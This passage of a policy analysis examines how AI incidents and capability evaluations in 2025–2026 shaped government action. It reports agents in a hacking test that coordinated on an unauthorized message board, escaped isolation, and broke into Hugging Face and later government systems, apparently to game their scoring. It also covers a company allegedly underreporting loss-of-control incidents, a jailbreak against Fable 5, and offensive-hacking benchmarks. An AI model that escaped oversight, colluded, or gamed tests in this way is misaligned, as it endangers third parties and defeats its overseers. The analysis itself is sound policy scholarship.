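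The European Union would probably have adopted some rules for general-purpose AI even without ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for models that could serve many purposes. The member states noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT's release. On December 6, 2022, six days after the release, they adopted a common position that included duties for general-purpose AI, in a text they had negotiated over the previous months. ChatGPT gave the European Parliament a reason to write much stricter rules in 2023. It also led to opposition. Companies in France and Germany were by then building their own models, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. They failed, but the final rules were lighter than Parliament's.

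### DeepSeek and a falling share price

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that could reason through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

Investors were reacting partly to a claim that DeepSeek had trained a comparable model for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier in a technical report on the model underlying R1. In the same report, DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

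Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he made his largest AI announcements of that month before the panic. He presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, on January 21, and signed an order to remove obstacles to American AI on January 23.

DeepSeek more clearly caused some narrower decisions. Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what it did with users' data, judged the answer inadequate and blocked the app on January 30. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices within days, and several South Korean ministries did the same. These officials had a specific question about where the data went and the authority to act on the answer, which is close to the instrumental use that Weiss described.

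People drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's model about American limits on chip exports to China. Critics argued that the limits had failed or had even led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success made the limits more important. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, and in July it agreed to allow the sales again. DeepSeek had not become weaker, so the reversal must have had another cause, most likely trade talks with China and Nvidia's lobbying.

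### Sudden harms and what follows them

Unlike a demonstration, which impresses people, an incident gives them someone to blame and something to prevent. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what governments do after disasters, using American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse, and becomes known to the public and officials at nearly the same time. The last condition matters because officials and interest groups can often manage bad news that comes out slowly.

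Birkland found that such events reliably bring attention but change policy much less reliably. Congress passed an oil pollution law within seventeen months of the Exxon Valdez spill off Alaska in March 1989, ending an argument that had gone on since the 1970s. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant got at least as much attention, but it hardened the positions of supporters and opponents, and Congress did much less. Hurricanes do enormous damage, but few organized groups press for better prevention, so politicians talk mainly about relief.

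In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Thomas Birkland argued that attention to an event leads to policy when the event matters to a large part of the public and stays in the news, organized groups take up the cause, and somebody has a proposal ready. Even the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, he argued, mostly opened the way for security measures that specialists had already suggested. His account fits Kingdon's closely and, like Kingdon's, is easier to apply after an event than before it.

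### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little human direction, were supposed to be isolated from the internet.

The best public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because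 of faults in the test, and had looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face said they wanted the answers.

The damage was small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intruders reached five customer datasets but affected no other models, applications or data that customers use. In Birkland's terms, the event mattered because it suggested that greater harm was possible.

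METR was open about the limits of its investigation, which covered roughly one week in July and left out both the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. The investigators relied on AI tools that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Despite these limits, the report gave officials far more detail than they had about any previous AI incident.

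### Pauses, subpoenas and a lawsuit

OpenAI acted first. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1 it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after another research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI pays for its own research, so these pauses count as a funder changing course, and each responded to specific, recent evidence. Both pauses were short, and training resumed without live internet access.

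The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry during the summer. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents. The commission needed no new law for this because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had told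 the public about only 27 of those incidents. Bonta wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lends this some support, describing similar escapes at Anthropic and dozens more incidents that METR had documented across the major companies. But Pusateri's reply doesn't address the charge of deception, which is about what OpenAI told the public.

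The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's claims are true, but his lawsuit is the government action most clearly tied to the break-in. The complaint centers on the break-in, the inquiry began after it, and it is hard to see what else would have led the state to sue this company this year. Bonta could act within four months partly because he used an existing general law on unfair competition and did not need new legislation.

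### From "hoax" to accord

President Trump had long opposed federal controls on AI. He revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and did not sign a fuller one of his own until June 2026. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but CBS News found that the White House had not published it by September 10.

That week several Anthropic insiders warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

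Trump responded on September 14 in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity, said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and presented himself as the only guardrail the technology needed. He also asked why industry leaders would want rules that might bankrupt them.

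Fifteen days later he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text is one page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

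On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The appointment gave the FTC chairman a part in running a partnership with two companies that his agency was investigating. The task force had adopted its charter by October 15 (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

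On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

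Trump moved from denying that there was a problem to setting up a body to deal with it, but he did not accept federal regulation. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Two members of his circle had already described something like the accord in September, while he was calling the danger a hoax. David Sacks, his AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop and not ask the government for rules. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes both remarks. When the companies signed the accord, Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility".

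### Why the White House moved

Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. The break-in alone cannot explain the accord, because Trump had known about it for eight weeks when he wrote his posts. But more incidents followed. On the day of the signing, Nextgov, the trade publication that ran *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), was also reporting that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. An attack on government systems is harder for a president to dismiss than an attack on a private company. No official has said that these incidents changed Trump's mind, so this is an inference from the dates.

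The warnings from researchers had the opposite effect at first. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction, and other insiders spoke out. Trump's posts were partly a reply to them. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts called the alarm a possible "psyop" timed for the election. A politician who dislikes experts can easily see those who call an industry dangerous as one more group of opponents. The warnings probably had a greater effect on the public, though most polls cannot separate it from the effect of the hacking.

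Those polls were bad for the president's position. Hashim and colleagues collected several:

- 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.
- 60% wanted to slow AI down to make it safe, even if China got ahead.
- 80% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause mass unemployment.

The same article reports that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' top issues, about level with crime. If public opinion had been the main influence, it should have pushed Trump toward binding rules rather than a promise by the companies to police themselves. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll that month which found that 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives.

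The congressional elections of November 3 explain the timing better. Trump's approval rating was at a record low, and Republicans in close races were breaking with him. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas and a strong Trump supporter, reversed his position and asked regulators to stop issuing new permits in a dispute over data centers, according to a photo caption in *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026). Such candidates could cite a White House event held five weeks before the vote.

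The task force set its deadlines a month after the election, when the administration could have let the accord fade. This is evidence against a purely electoral explanation, but it is not decisive. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January, which gives the White House and the companies a new reason to show that voluntary controls work before the new Congress writes compulsory ones.

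Trump's main argument against controls rested on China, so a change in relations could have weakened it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on September 20, and Xi Jinping came to Washington that week for a state dinner, with Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the expected guests. The United States then announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. That made it awkward to say that only China gained from worrying about AI's dangers. The talks probably made the accord easier to sign, but they don't explain why it took the form of promises by American companies.

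The companies' own wishes help explain that. Huang thought the fears were overblown, while Amodei wanted development to slow down, but both could sign a one-page text with no penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The White House also did not need to invent a policy in two weeks, because it had finished a voluntary testing framework in August and left it unpublished. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported on September 15 that the administration was already split over whether to rein in AI, which suggests that some officials were waiting for a chance to use the framework.

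Together, the dates suggest a mixed explanation. The incidents gave the White House a problem it had to address, and the election made September a bad time to keep denying it. Neither required such a mild agreement, and its mildness seems to reflect what the president's advisers and the companies were willing to accept. The case closely matches Birkland's conditions of a run of alarming news, a worried public and a ready-made proposal. The organized groups that wanted binding federal rules did not get them.

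The record is still limited. Reporters wrote nearly all of it within days of the events, often from anonymous sources, and the minutes and drafts that would show who changed the president's mind are not public. The first things outsiders can check about the accord will be whether all six companies have hired their auditors by December 31 and what those auditors are allowed to examine.

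## Capability evaluations: the Claude Mythos case of 2026

Officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in after it had happened. They can learn of such dangers earlier from a capability evaluation, in which testers give an AI model a dangerous task under controlled conditions and record how far it gets. The best-documented case of governments reacting to such a test involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and withheld from the public because of its hacking skills.

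Over the next four months, British ministers wrote an open letter to business, President Trump signed an order on testing advanced models, and his commerce secretary used export law to force two newer Anthropic models offline. The British ministers relied on their own government's tests. The American officials went much further but gave much less evidence for their actions.

### How the institute tested the model

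Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the government's 2023 taskforce, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since that year. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. Testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a vulnerable computer system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. The institute grades its puzzles from beginner to expert and averaged five runs of each model on the expert ones. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

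Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The testers told the model to attack, gave it a way into the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company's page on the restricted release, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how much of the text the model read rather than wrote.

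Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. The institute warned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

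These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

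### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are few, so the 30% success rate is a rough estimate. If the model's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) counts the ways to choose which k attempts succeed. With a true rate of about 7%, three or more successes would turn up in only 2.5% of such experiments. With a true rate of about 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. Any rate between those two fits the result reasonably well. The table applies the same calculation to this result and to three others on The Last Ones, one of them from a newer version of Mythos Preview.

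| Model | Completed attacks | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges overlap a good deal. If Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps adds less evidence of a difference than it seems to. Mythos Preview's ten attempts took about 220 steps, an average of 22, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

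The simulated network was thus modest evidence of a large gap between the two models. But a government mostly needed to know whether any model could finish such an attack unaided, and three completions showed that one could. Even if the true success rate were 7%, an attacker who could keep trying would succeed about once in fifteen attempts. On a real network the failed attempts might well alert defenders, so their absence from the simulation matters a great deal.

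AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. The rise from three completions to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favor nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before. GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so Anthropic was not the only company with a model that could complete it.

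The same post explains how the institute measures the speed of progress. The institute estimates how long a human expert would take to solve each puzzle in one set. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time on a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

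Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, but none of the institute's puzzles was long enough to show how far. The set had only six puzzles of eight hours or more, and the model solved all six on every run.

### The ministers' letter

Anthropic was the first to act. On April 7 it gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It promised up to $100 million in free use and announced that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

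Willison (2026), an independent programmer, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, published the same day. Others doubted that the danger was the whole reason for it. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, the profession spent a week debating whether the model was a breakthrough or "marketing theater". A company planning to sell shares gains from a reputation for building dangerously powerful models, but it also loses sales by holding back its best product, and Anthropic was giving away much of what it did supply.

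While the debate continued, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial companies to discuss what the model could do to their industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places the meeting at the time of the first preview. This suggests that they acted on Anthropic's account and had not seen the British results.

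On April 15 Liz Kendall, Britain's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, signed the open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, gave three pieces of evidence:

- AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.
- AISI assessed that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.
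- OpenAI had announced the night before that it was expanding its own program to give security specialists restricted access to its models.

The first claim is a fair summary of the results. The second is less precise, because the institute's published estimate was 4.7 months and covered only the length of puzzles in what the institute itself called a narrow set, not capabilities in general. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, compared with about sixfold for 4.7 months and nearly threefold for eight months. The institute may have given ministers a newer figure that took Mythos Preview into account, since METR's similar estimate for software tasks falls from 4.2 months to 4 when the model is included.

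A week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited the same evaluation when it wrote to operators of essential services, but described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models. Both descriptions have some support in the institute's post, which reported continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the simulated attack.

Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber risk, companies to obtain a government-backed security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and everyone to sign up for a free warning service. They acknowledged that Britain already recommended these measures against ordinary hackers. The letter came with no new money or rules, and the main cybersecurity bill was already before Parliament. The evaluation clearly and quickly influenced what ministers told the public, but there is no record of a change of course that followed from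 it. The response was reasonable given the results, because the model had beaten networks without the kind of basic defenses the ministers recommended.

### The order Trump pulled, and the one he signed

The US government first responded to the alarm with more testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that a group of developers agreed on May 5 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. The agreements did not allow officials to block a release.

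Some in the administration wanted that power. Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted. According to CSIS, a leaked version of the order that officials drafted for May 21 asked companies only to share their models voluntarily, 90 days in advance.

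Trump canceled the signing ceremony, which the heads of technology companies were due to attend, at the last minute. According to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks had intervened shortly before. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks then secured a shorter review window, kept the scheme voluntary despite colleagues who wanted it compulsory, and pushed with Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, for a sentence ruling out licensing.

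Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. One of its two main parts, on defense, gave agencies 30 days to begin strengthening federal computer systems and required the Treasury to set up a "clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and distribute repairs.

The other part, on testing, required officials to create a classified benchmark of AI hacking skills within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide what score makes a system a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorize compulsory licenses or permits.

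That last sentence was a smaller setback for supporters of licensing than it appears. Just Security, a journal of national security law, pointed out that Trump could lawfully have imposed a licensing system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or by asking Congress for a new one.

The order also relied on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had to do much of the defensive work, had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees.

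### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

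On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. At least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

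Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

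Neither power fit the case well. Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which implies that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave some basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but called a worldwide license requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

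The evidence was weaker than the legal argument. Reuters, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he feared such diversion. Anthropic replied that night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), objecting that the letter contained no specific details. The company said it had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

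Suspending the models on this evidence makes sense only if Mythos-level hacking skills are dangerous and the jailbreak gives people access to them. AISI's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview support the first condition, at least for poorly defended networks. The second is less well supported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws when the company repeated the Amazon work with them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do that too, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

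Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others shared its view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask and that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The administration has not published the report or a technical answer. A person familiar with its thinking complained of the company's "lack of seriousness" and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the episode.

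Lutnick partly reversed himself on June 26. In a letter seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), he allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 the government also lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

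Between the two dates, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests by mistake. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Anthropic's statement on the first night included the most important finding, that weaker models could do the same work, but this did not prevent the suspension. By the end of June the company had offered the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. These concessions probably helped end the dispute at least as much as the technical evidence did.

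A dispute from earlier in the year may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) reports speculation that officials were singling the company out. But hostility to one company cannot be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so the working threshold in June was a comparison with one company's product.

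### The unpublished framework

The August framework was supposed to replace such improvisation. The White House announced that it had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or say which companies had seen them. The order had made the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would broadcast them to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

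People who attended the briefings described parts of the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is a closed one, meaning users cannot download it, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Several officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

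Leaving out open models is hard to defend on security grounds, since developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The omission fits the administration's wish to promote American technology better than the worry about hacking. The companies at the White House briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller developers complained that they could not tell whether it would apply to them. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments.

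The public also lost a source of test results in June, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models for it. But AISI has published how many times it ran its test and what its test networks lacked, while even the title of the American test is not public.

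The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that independent research centers with security clearances check the evaluations. One candidate is MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which ran DARPA's neural network study in 1987.

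### Which evidence moved which decision

Officials received three kinds of evidence about Mythos at different times in the spring of 2026. The table lists them alongside the main government decisions.

| Decision | Anthropic's own claims | Flaws found in real software | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US meeting with banks, April | The likely cause | Known mainly through Anthropic | Probably not yet available |
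| British letter, April 15 | Mentioned | Not cited | The main evidence |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | In the background | Reflected in the clearinghouse | Public, but not cited |
| Suspension, June 12 | Disputed by officials | Amazon's small set of flaws | Not cited |

Anthropic's claims had the widest influence because they came first. They also reached the bankers directly, since JPMorganChase was a launch partner. CSIS traces the executive order to Mythos and describes the model in Anthropic's words. Anthropic's decision to withhold its best product probably persuaded people more than its statements did, because the company gave something up by doing so.

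The flaws in real software are in one respect the best evidence of the three, because nobody built those programs to be broken. The *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, a reading list on the website gwern.net, includes an account by Firefox's developers, who fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous fifteen months combined, and a report of a vulnerability in curl, a tool many programs use to transfer data. Anthropic announced on June 2 that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to mythos.one, a fan-style reference site.

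These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, which few of the reports supply. A large team that searches old code with any new tool will find many bugs, and how many count as serious depends on who grades them. Most of the reports also came too late to affect the April decisions, and the 10,000 figure appeared on the day Trump signed the order. The reports could still have influenced the order's contents. The clearinghouse deals with finding flaws and distributing repairs. Anthropic's partners had been doing that work since April, and AISI's simulated attack did not measure it.

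The independent tests had their clearest effect in Britain, where they meant that Kendall and Jarvis did not have to rely on the word of the company that made the model when they warned the country. The tests also helped end the argument among security professionals. Resilient Cyber was persuaded when AISI published similar results for GPT-5.5 two weeks after those for Mythos, because two rival companies were unlikely to be staging the same publicity stunt.

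The influence of the British results in Washington is much harder to find. The order names no model, test or incident. American officials may have seen those results, or better ones of their own. Classified tests would leave no public trace. But according to the public record, the government ordered a benchmark and then suspended two models ten days later without waiting for it.

### Did Mythos change American policy?

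Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, analysts at CSIS, think the order changed very little. They point out that it is voluntary and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so they think it mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. They think the cut from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about national security and others who shared the industry's fear that regulation would slow innovation. They see the delay in signing and the softer wording as further signs of how much influence technology executives have over the White House.

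The German Marshall Fund, a think tank concerned with relations between America and Europe, saw "a small but meaningful shift" in an administration that had talked only about speed and now accepted that government had a role in security. The Fund attributed the shift to Mythos and the coming midterm elections, at a time when almost twice as many voters viewed AI negatively as positively. The Federation of American Scientists called the order "a significant shift" because the government would now have its own classified way of assessing AI models.

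They disagree less than these phrases suggest. The German Marshall Fund also wrote that the order was far from a U-turn, and the Federation agreed that it kept the voluntary approach. They judge the order against different baselines. It is tiny compared with the licensing system that Hassett had floated in May, but any federal review of unreleased models is a reversal from January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and its reporting duties.

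The German Marshall Fund published its assessment on June 8, four days before the suspension, and, like CSIS, it judged only the order. The suspension changes the picture considerably, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to volunteer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the voluntary program had turned into compulsory preapproval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a think tank from the opposite side of politics, reached much the same conclusion about the August framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

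This seems the better reading of what happened, although "licensing" overstates it. A licensing system has criteria that a company can meet and decisions that it can appeal, and developers had neither in June. The change is real, but it depends on the willingness of particular officials to use a doubtful power, and they could stop as quickly as they started. The voluntary accord of September did not make the change firmer.

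Mythos was only one cause. Even without it, the poll numbers would have been the same and Trump's populist supporters would still have campaigned for vetting AI, and that pressure might have produced some gesture before the midterms. But only Anthropic's announcement and the scramble that followed plausibly explain why the gesture was a hacking benchmark under the NSA.

A court may still rule on the legal power behind the suspension. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in June to have Lutnick's letter struck down as beyond his legal authority. Lutnick has lifted the controls on Fable 5, so the judge may decide that there is nothing left to settle. That would leave it unclear whether a future commerce secretary could respond to an alarming report in the same way.

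## Thresholds agreed in advance: can a test result bind a government?

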